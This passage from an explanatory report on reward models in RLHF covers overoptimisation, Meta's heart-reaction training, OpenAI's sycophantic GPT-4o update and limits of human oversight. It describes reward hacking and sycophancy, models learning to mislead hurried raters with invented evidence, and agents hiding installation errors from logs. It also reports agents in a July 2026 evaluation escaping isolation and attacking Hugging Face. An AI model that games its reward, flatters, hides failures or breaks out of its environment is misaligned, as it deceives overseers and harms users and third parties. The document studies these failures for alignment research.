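The experiments so far measured policies by another reward model's scores or by tests of skill. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the paper that introduced PPE. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each ranked the responses, and for each prompt the team paired a model's top-ranked response, as the chosen one, with a response at a randomly drawn rank, as the rejected one. They then trained a copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. Users of Chatbot Arena compared the nine resulting chatbots and three without this training, not knowing which was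 which, and cast 12,190 votes.

The best chatbot scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the language model they started from, which scored 1178, although differences that small are within the margin of error. A larger reward model did not always produce a better chatbot. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model produced one that scored 1204, while the 20-billion-parameter version produced one that scored 1173.

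In this study, a reward model's accuracy on individual human choices was the best single predictor of the Arena score of the chatbot trained with it, with a correlation of about 0.77. Accuracy in the reward model's weaker categories, such as coding or hard prompts, predicted the score slightly better, at up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. A reward model's ability to rank 20 existing chatbots overall had almost no relation to the Arena score, so the high ranking correlations that come from averaging over many prompts are a poor guide to usefulness in training.

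Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results. This is weak evidence that high scores do harm, because the researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their scores varied little. The positive correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain, because with nine reward models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures before naming the best, and the accuracy test and the final votes came from the same website, which should make prediction easier.

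### Why the conclusions differ

Two other papers from 2024 found a weaker link. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, by Xueru Wen and colleagues, found that accuracy correlated positively but only weakly with the quality of the trained policy, and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, by Yanjun Chen and colleagues, found that moderately accurate reward models trained better question-answering systems than highly accurate ones did. Both teams, like Razin and colleagues, used a reward model in place of human judges.

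Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, report a much closer link, but they measured a different kind of accuracy. Their benchmark, MRMBench, leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a small classifier on its hidden state to predict labels for qualities such as harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. They then trained the same starting policy with PPO separately on each of ten reward models, and measured how often the trained policy's responses beat those of the starting policy. For each of six qualities, the classifier's accuracy correlated with this win rate at above 0.8.

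The ten reward models differed only in the amount of training data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and in which of two base models they used. More data probably improved both the hidden state and the scores, so almost any sensible measure of quality might have predicted the win rates. A classifier can also find information in the hidden state that the reward model's score doesn't use. The high correlations therefore don't show that people could use MRMBench to choose between reward models from different developers.

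Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how each study used the scores. The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues used them only to rank responses, so scores of 1.00 and 0.99 had the same effect as 1 and 0. Low reward variance therefore could not slow training in the way the theorem describes. Accuracy most often failed to predict the result for PPO and similar methods, which also use the size of the gaps between scores. Frick and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to PPO.

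The answer also depends on how the trained system is judged. Training with a reward model could make a system's replies more appealing and win it more votes on Arena without raising its score in mathematics. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena results for the style of the replies, a reward model's accuracy on human choices predicted the results slightly less well, while its accuracy at spotting correct answers predicted them as well as before.

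### What to measure besides accuracy

A developer can start by sampling several responses from the current policy to the prompts planned for training, having people label pairs of them, and measuring how often the reward model agrees with the labels. Accuracy for each type of prompt is more useful than one average, since a weak category may matter more than a strong one. For best-of-n sampling, the most relevant measure is the quality of the response the reward model picks from the n, because mistakes in ranking the others don't affect the output.

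For reinforcement learning, the same responses can also be used to measure reward variance, without extra labelling. If the reward model gives nearly equal scores to responses that people find clearly different, training is likely to be slow. High variance is a good sign only if the reward model's ranking matches the labels. Accuracy and variance both need to be measured again as the policy changes.

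It may also help to check how closely the policy's responses resemble the reward model's labelled examples. Huo and colleagues discarded responses whose hidden states lay far from groups of labelled examples, and the trained policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Discarding the same number at random gave a win rate of 54.3%. Each win rate comes from a single run, so the gain may be smaller in general.

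Malik and colleagues recommend that developers using PPO take the training data and method behind the top reward model on a leaderboard and apply them to a model from the policy's own lineage, rather than simply download the top model. The most direct way to check a reward model is a trial run with the actual policy and training method, evaluated by people or reliable tests rather than by the reward model itself. A very short trial can still mislead, because a reward model that produces the fastest early gains may do worse than a more accurate one later in training.

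## What happens when a system is trained hard against the prediction?

Training moves a policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Predicted reward and real quality usually rise together at first. Overoptimisation sets in later, when predicted reward keeps rising but real quality falls. This can happen even with a reward model that does very well on a fixed test.

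### How selection finds rare errors

Suppose a policy can give 1,000 different replies to the ibuprofen question, all equally likely. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly but gives the top score to one bad reply, which cites an invented study as evidence that the two drugs are safe together. The reward model can misrank only the pairs that include this reply, so its pairwise accuracy is at least 99.8%. A test on 200 random pairs would miss the bad reply two times in three.

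A user who receives a random reply gets the bad one once in a thousand times. Best-of-n sampling returns it whenever it appears among the n candidates, which happens with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 1.6% for 16 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000.

Reinforcement learning with no KL penalty would eventually produce the bad reply every time, because no other reply scores higher. With a penalty of weight β, the best attainable policy reweights the replies by e^(r/β), where r is a reply's score. If the bad reply scores 1 and the others score 0, this policy gives the bad reply 13% of the time when β is 0.2 and 96% of the time when β is 0.1, even though the reward model's accuracy is the same in both cases.

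### Low average error and high regret

Regret is the difference in quality between the best available policy and the policy that training produces. A simple case shows how it relates to the reward model's error. Let true quality range from 0 to 1, and let ε be the average size of that error over the test data.

If the average error on the test data is ε and every possible response makes up at least a share m of that data, the error on any single response is at most ε/m. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring response then has a regret of at most 2ε/m, so a low enough average error guarantees low regret. With 1,000 equally common responses, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. Real chatbots can produce vastly more responses, which makes m so small that nobody could reach or even measure the required error.

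Suppose a bad response makes up less than a fraction ε of the test data. A reward model could score that response highest and everything else correctly, and still have an average error below ε. A policy that maximised the score would always give the bad response.

Fluri and colleagues prove more general versions of both results in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They consider decision problems with finitely many states and actions, and measure error as an average over a fixed data distribution. If that distribution covers every combination of state and action, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are data distributions where a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.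 The proofs don't establish how often ordinary training produces such a reward model.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give a limit that depends on how strongly a system selects. Let w be the factor by which selection multiplies a response's starting probability, and let s be the square root of the average of (w − 1)² over the starting responses. Then

|real gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ · s

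where σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's error over the starting responses. In the example with 1,000 replies, σ is 0.0316. A policy that always gives the bad reply has an s of 31.6, so the limit is 0.999. If all the replies are in fact equally good, the predicted gain is 0.999 and the real gain is zero. One large error on a rare response is therefore the worst case for an error of that overall size.

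### The 2022 experiment with a synthetic judge

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters is expensive, because the effects are often small and each level of optimisation needs many fresh judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" model in place of the human rater, and treated its score as the true quality of a response.

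The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

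best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. Both are fitted separately for each method, and the second formula doesn't hold very close to d = 0. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

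With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve looks like this.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The peak is at d = α/2β, or 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. With these values, 16 samples already give about four-fifths of the greatest possible gain, and the decline after the peak is slow. A developer who draws a handful of candidates for each question would stay well short of the peak. With a worse reward model, which has a larger β, the peak would come after far fewer samples.

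The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to raise or lower quality by the same amount. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality kept rising for longer. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because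 it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error alone would make the proxy overestimate the policy's improvement, but it would not make the policy worse. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, 1 point above average in quality. Half of the apparent gain comes from noise, but selecting for higher scores always raises average quality.

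Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout the labelled examples, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any of those examples, and at that length the rule no longer holds. On this view, β measures how badly the reward model generalises to the responses that optimisation produces.

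The gold model gives consistent labels, so the experiment leaves out the disagreements and mistakes of human raters. The gold and proxy models also came from the same GPT-3 family, so their scores may have agreed more closely than a reward model's scores agree with people's ratings. At best, the gold score stands for a person's rating, not for the real quality of the answer.

The researchers also warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate the evaluator deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. That caveat matters more now that systems can act on the process that scores them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation broke out of their isolated environments and attacked the company Hugging Face in pursuit of a high score. The agents weren't being trained against a model of human judgement, but Formenti and colleagues cite the incident as a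 reason for their own work.

### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall also appears in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement-learning formula to results from these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The evidence for a rise followed by a fall is therefore stronger than for either exact formula. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

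Gao's team found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. The true qualities of the possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons are available, chosen without knowing the qualities, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. A policy with KL divergence K can then improve average quality by at most

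σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The first term in the braces reproduces the √KL rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The second is a limit set by the labels. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, it is about 8.7, so a KL divergence beyond 8.7 cannot raise the limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only about 2.3 to it. The distance developers can let the policy move therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of labels.

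To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score from best-of-n sampling followed the square root of log M (R² of 0.992) much more closely than M itself (0.571). Log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the slow growth is more certain than the square root. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

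The theory explains why gains run out but not why quality falls, because the formula describes the best possible use of the labels. The experiments selected among, or reweighted, responses from a fixed language model, without training a policy or using human labels.

A general preference model, which compares pairs of responses without scoring them individually, may be easier to exploit than an ordinary reward model. Formenti and colleagues argue for this heuristically but don't measure it. The argument is plausible partly because a general preference model can be wrong in more ways. For 1,000 responses, it has to get 499,500 separate probabilities right, while an ordinary reward model produces 1,000 scores that determine every comparison.

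### Robots that stop opening drawers

Bakshi and Bose tested strong selection on simulated robots rather than language models. They started with a policy that copies demonstrations. At each step, a planner generates 256 short sequences of actions close to what the starting policy would do, and a reward model trained on preference pairs scores them. The planner then averages the sequences, weighting them by score, and carries out the first action of the result. "Hard" search puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring sequences, much like best-of-n sampling.

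On one task, the copied policy opened a drawer in 10 out of 10 runs without any search. One of the researchers then labelled 300 pairs of video clips without knowing the true ranking. A reward model trained on these labels predicted held-out labels with 97% accuracy, the highest of any reward model in the study. With hard search against this model, the robot opened the drawer in 0 out of 20 runs. In recorded episodes, it pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

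The trouble came mostly from 55 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs the labeller had decided, hard search never opened it, even with those pairs in their true order. The planner has to choose among sequences that differ only slightly, so it needs the reward model to judge small differences correctly. Accuracy tests that leave out ties are a poor measure of this ability.

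The copied policy was already good at opening drawers, so search could make it much worse but only slightly better. Search improved performance on another task, opening a window, with every number of labels tested. Within each task, performance roughly followed the same quadratic curve in d as Gao's best-of-n results. On the drawer task with 500 computer-generated labels, however, any amount of search lowered performance.

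Held-out accuracy did not predict these outcomes. That 500-label reward model was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's own candidate sequences correlated only weakly (0.07) with their true value. For a simulated hopping robot, a reward model that looked poor on the labelled data gave scores that correlated at 0.66 with the true value of the planner's candidates. The reward models were small, two people supplied the new human labels, and most results average ten runs, so the exact figures may not carry over to language models.

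### Meta's "Love" reactions

Meta's work on heart reactions is one of the few published cases in which a company trained a chatbot against predicted reactions and then counted the real ones. Its prediction model, P[Love], had forecast hearts for ten earlier chatbot versions with a correlation of 0.95, and Han and colleagues then used it as a reward.

The team chose hearts because they were easy to interpret and because new users who gave more of them were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They trained P[Love] on a million conversations and made sure that its scores depended little on length, so that length would not be an easy way to gain reward. They knew that it sometimes penalised justified refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and they relied on separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

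They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. The helpfulness and safety rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, while the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | No P[Love] | Moderate (0.1) | Aggressive (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
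| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and from just under 1% to 19% for the moderate one.

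The chatbots became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. The chatbots also began to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave a heart when they sign off. The trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions and used phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" more often. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version said goodbye each time.

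P[Love] still predicted hearts fairly well during this training. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The prediction was somewhat too high both times, but sampling error could account for the difference. In Gao's experiment, the quantity that the proxy was trained to predict eventually fell. At Meta, hearts rose as intended, but qualities that hearts don't measure got worse. A better predictor of hearts would not have prevented this, and might have learned even more precisely that goodbyes get hearts.

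The size of the loss is harder to judge. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model and has no natural zero, so the drop from 1.53 to 1.28 doesn't mean that helpfulness fell by 16%. Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both trained versions, and the published results give no margin of error for the rise. The developers considered the moderate version a good balance between hearts and helpfulness.

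### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

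The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. In some cases it also saw memory make the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened in general.

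Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To see how this can happen, suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.5 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.2 points in the flattering reply's favour. The honest reply still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but after all three the flattering reply leads by 0.1. A policy trained for long enough would then switch to flattery.

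Before release, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update because of the users' response. Thumbs ratings were both a source of reward in training and one of the measures in these user trials, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups through flattery could also do well in the trials.

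OpenAI didn't explain how it turned thumbs ratings into a reward, so the many accounts that treat the episode as a reward model going wrong go beyond what it disclosed. The company may have trained a model to predict the ratings, as Meta did with hearts, or used them in some other way. It also published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so its explanation is an early assessment by people who could see the data. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about how much of the harm came from the thumbs signal, but it is still good evidence that user approval can push training in a harmful direction and that the resulting model can pass a live test.

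### KL penalties and early stopping

The most common defence is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. In the example with 1,000 replies, a policy that always gives the bad reply has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the starting policy, so a limit below that rules it out.

A KL penalty works less well against errors on common responses, because it depends on how unusual a response is for the starting policy, not on whether the response is wrong. If one in four of the starting policy's ibuprofen replies is the warm but dangerous one, always giving that reply requires a KL divergence of only log 4, or 1.4, which is less than that of best-of-16 sampling. A limit strict enough to prevent this failure would also prevent most useful learning.

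Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, but those trained with it had higher proxy scores, so the proxy overstated their quality by more. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and note that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can greatly alter its behaviour while the KL divergence stays low.

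Other penalties restrict extreme reweighting more strongly. Bakshi and Bose tested one based on s, the measure of selection in their limit. It performed about as well as a KL penalty at the same distance from the starting behaviour, so it helped mainly by keeping the planner closer to that behaviour.

Developers can also stop training before quality falls. Gao's team could see where to stop because they had the gold score. In production, developers need fresh human judgements or a test independent of the reward, since the reward keeps rising even as quality falls. The number of training steps is a poor guide, because the speed of training also depends on reward variance. Human comparisons are slow to reveal the peak, because it takes roughly 2,400 votes to measure a preference rate to within 2 percentage points, and the true differences near the peak are often smaller than that.

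For average quality this may not matter much, because the curve is flat near its peak. It matters more for rare and serious failures, which can become common while the average still looks fine. Meta's case also had no single peak. Hearts were still rising at the highest weight tested, but helpfulness was already lower at the first step.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on different data or from different random starting points. Developers can average their scores, or lower the score when the models disagree, so that the policy gets less reward for responses whose scores are uncertain.

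Combining reward models works well if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five reward models overrates a different one of the 1,000 ibuprofen replies by 1 point. Averaging their scores reduces each error to 0.2 points. With β = 0.1, the policy then gives one of the five overrated replies 3.6% of the time, whereas a policy trained on a single reward model gives its one overrated reply 96% of the time. If all five models overrate the same reply by 1 point, averaging doesn't reduce the error, and there is no disagreement to penalise.

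Real reward models fall in between. Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts and compared their average prediction with the choices of a language model acting as the rater. The average prediction was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons, and on 40.6% of the tenth where the five models disagreed most. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but that tenth contains only about one-sixth of the errors.

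The robot experiments show how much depends on the kind of error. These are the results for opening the drawer with hard search.

| Method | 500 computer-generated labels | 300 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 11 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs |
| Five models, minus a penalty for disagreement | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Search limited by a check on 100 new pairs | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The ensemble solved the problem with one set of labels but hardly helped with the other. Reward models trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes, and the disagreement between the models understated the real spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

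The method in the last row measures how well the reward models rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates, then limits the search based on the result. With the human-labelled reward models, it ruled out searching every time, so the robot stayed safe but the reward models brought no benefit. The true ranking of the 100 pairs also came from the simulator, which a real developer wouldn't have. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked the pairs instead, the method overestimated the reward model's accuracy, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened the drawer in all 10.

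### Fresh labels on the policy's new outputs

Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements of the policy's current outputs deals directly with the unfamiliar responses that Gao's team blamed for the fall in quality. If the total distance d is split into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, their formula implies that the final gold score rises by

β · d · log k

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, the predicted gold score is 1.8 after one round and 4.3 after four. This prediction is probably optimistic. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances simply add up, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. Repeated labelling also does not remove the part of the loss that comes from ordinary noise in the scores.

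In an experiment by Bakshi and Bose, the source of the labels mattered more than their number. They used half of their 500 computer-generated labels on episodes from the planner itself. Under hard search, the robot then opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 when all the labels came from older data. Adding the ensemble penalty raised this to 10 of 10, which matched the performance of 2,000 labels on older data.

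People can't label everything a new policy writes, so developers have to choose what to show them, and the search for disputed pairs that Formenti and colleagues propose could help. Of the pairs that their two trained language models produced, 9.6% were both highly disputed and wrongly ranked by the ensemble, compared with 4.4% for untrained models. The search made errors easier to find even though the ensemble wrongly ranked fewer of the trained models' pairs overall (19.4% against 34.3%). The researchers have not yet tested whether labelling these pairs makes a reward model harder to exploit.

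New labels also reflect the weaknesses of the people who give them. Another round of hurried ratings would not correct the dangerous ibuprofen reply, because the raters would approve it again. Another round of hearts would probably have confirmed that users like goodbyes. A policy may even learn to make errors that raters can't detect, and new labels would then reinforce them.

### Several reward signals

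A second reward can penalise responses that exploit the first. Meta relied on its safety reward to offset P[Love]'s bias against refusals, and safety violations rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. OpenAI's primary reward signal apparently limited sycophancy until the April update weakened that signal.

Both cases also show that the outcome depends heavily on how the rewards are weighted. Raising the weight on P[Love] from 0 to 0.3 reduced the helpfulness reward's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%, although its own weight stayed at 0.7. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights and inspecting the results was an effective way to limit the damage, but this requires someone to notice the damage. At Meta, people noticed the goodbyes when they read the responses, while OpenAI had no measure that would have clearly shown the sycophancy.

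A weighted sum also allows a large gain on one reward to offset a loss on another. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they left this for future work. A goodbye would then earn reward at the natural end of a conversation but not in reply to an unclear question. The rule would still depend on the helpfulness model accurately scoring the responses that the policy learns to write, and training would favour any unhelpful response that this model mistakenly scores highly.

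## Can predicted judgements replace human oversight?

Human oversight means that people look at what an AI system does, judge it, and correct it when it goes wrong. A reward model can score millions of outputs a day, so developers might hope that its predictions could take over most of this work. The argument for letting them do so has four premises:

1. People can judge the work well enough for their verdicts to be worth predicting.
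2. The reward model predicts those verdicts accurately.
3. It stays accurate on new kinds of work.
4. It stays accurate when a policy trains on its predictions.

Better reward models could strengthen the last three premises, for which the evidence is currently mixed. A good reward model predicts about three-quarters of people's clear preferences between chatbot replies. But tests hardly cover work that raters can't assess, and policies trained hard against a reward model learn to exploit its errors.

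Predicting raters' verdicts more accurately cannot make the raters better judges of the work. Suppose raters approve 40% of a policy's wrong answers and reject the other 60%. A reward model that predicts every verdict correctly will reward the same 40%. If training then removes all the wrong answers that raters would reject, they will approve all the wrong answers that remain.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

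Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether something like this happens with real people. They trained two small language models with PPO and asked people to judge the outputs from before and after training. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and wrote an argument for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve assigned problems.

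The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other to votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The programming result therefore shows the effect of a reward that imitates human checking, but it doesn't involve a learned reward model.

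Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
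|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters approved more of the outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. In the first row, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

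Lack of effort doesn't explain these results, because the raters used their full three minutes on passages written before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the reward. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often, so the likely cause was the flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning in general.

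After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programs written after training were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. In one example, only the program written after training passed the rater's tests, even though it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the earlier program passed 58.3%.

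Raters in the reading experiment had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which is roughly 3,750 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. People without a time limit had established the right answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on hurried judgements, but it doesn't show that people are unable to judge this work.

Raters' approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points with both reward models for the reading task, even though the training verdicts on similar arguments came from people who had no time limit. The experiment covers only two tasks and two language models, both small and old by current standards. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but their remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

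### Raters who see only part of the work

More time doesn't help a rater who never sees the relevant facts. An agent may run hundreds of commands but show its user only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a policy learns when raters judge it by such a log.

In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then either stop or try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. If it tries, it can let any error appear in the log or suppress error messages. The driver is worth 1 point to the rater and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt is worth −5 points if the log shows it and −6 if the agent hides it, because the rater dislikes hidden failures.

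Suppose the log shows only that the driver was a success. The agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. A rater who considers these equally likely values the log at −2. If the log shows the failure, the total is −4. Hiding a failure therefore earns 2 points more than reporting it, even though the rater would rate it lower if they knew.

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the three policies compare as follows.

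| Policy | Real average value | Average value as the rater judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A reward model that predicted this rater perfectly would train the agent to hide its errors. With these values, the agent gets more reward by hiding errors as long as the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 83%.

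More suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the driver, which has a value of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure values that choice at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging has an average value of −2.5, and the rater values it correctly because nothing is hidden. Training therefore favours trying to install CUDA, which will probably fail, over stopping after the driver.

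Lang and colleagues call the hiding "deceptive inflation" and the wasteful proof "overjustification". Neither definition requires an intent to deceive. They prove that if training on such feedback produces a policy worse than the best one, and the best policy would not have scored equally well on that feedback, then the trained policy shows at least one of these faults. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that a given situation always produces the same log. It shows that the incentive exists, but not how often real agents act on it. The researchers' experiments used a simulated rater in the same small examples.

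### Crediting feedback to what the rater believed

Developers could correct some mistaken feedback if they knew what the rater believed. In an early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes gave it credit for a grasp when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating the praise as feedback on the grasp the rater believed had happened, rather than on what the hand did.

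They assume that people value an outcome by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. The real value is

G = Σ (strength of each feature × its value to the rater)

and the feedback uses the same formula with the strengths that the rater believes are present. Suppose a rater sees what looks like a smooth, successful grasp and scores it 5, then sees a smooth movement that clearly misses and scores it 1. If developers know these beliefs, they can work out that smoothness is worth 1 and grasping 4. If the first hand never touched the ball, its corrected score is 1.

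This fails if the rater always believes that two features occur together. If every clip that looks smooth also looks like a grasp, the scores show only that the two features are worth 5 in total. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and prove that it disappears if the rater's beliefs across all the observations linearly span every combination of features that can really occur.

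The same ambiguity affects the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so it is impossible to tell from the feedback whether the rater values those two cases differently. Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the simulated rater's exact beliefs in four test cases. The algorithm found the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, it still learned to hide errors.

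In practice, nobody has an exact list of what a rater believes. Lang and Forré propose using a capable language model's internal features to represent what really happened, and an adapted version of the model to represent what the rater thinks happened. The adapted version would have to miss whatever the rater misses, which they describe as the most speculative part of the proposal. They haven't tested it, and it requires detailed knowledge of raters' blind spots, which developers are least likely to have for work that is hard to judge.

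### Differences that raters don't notice

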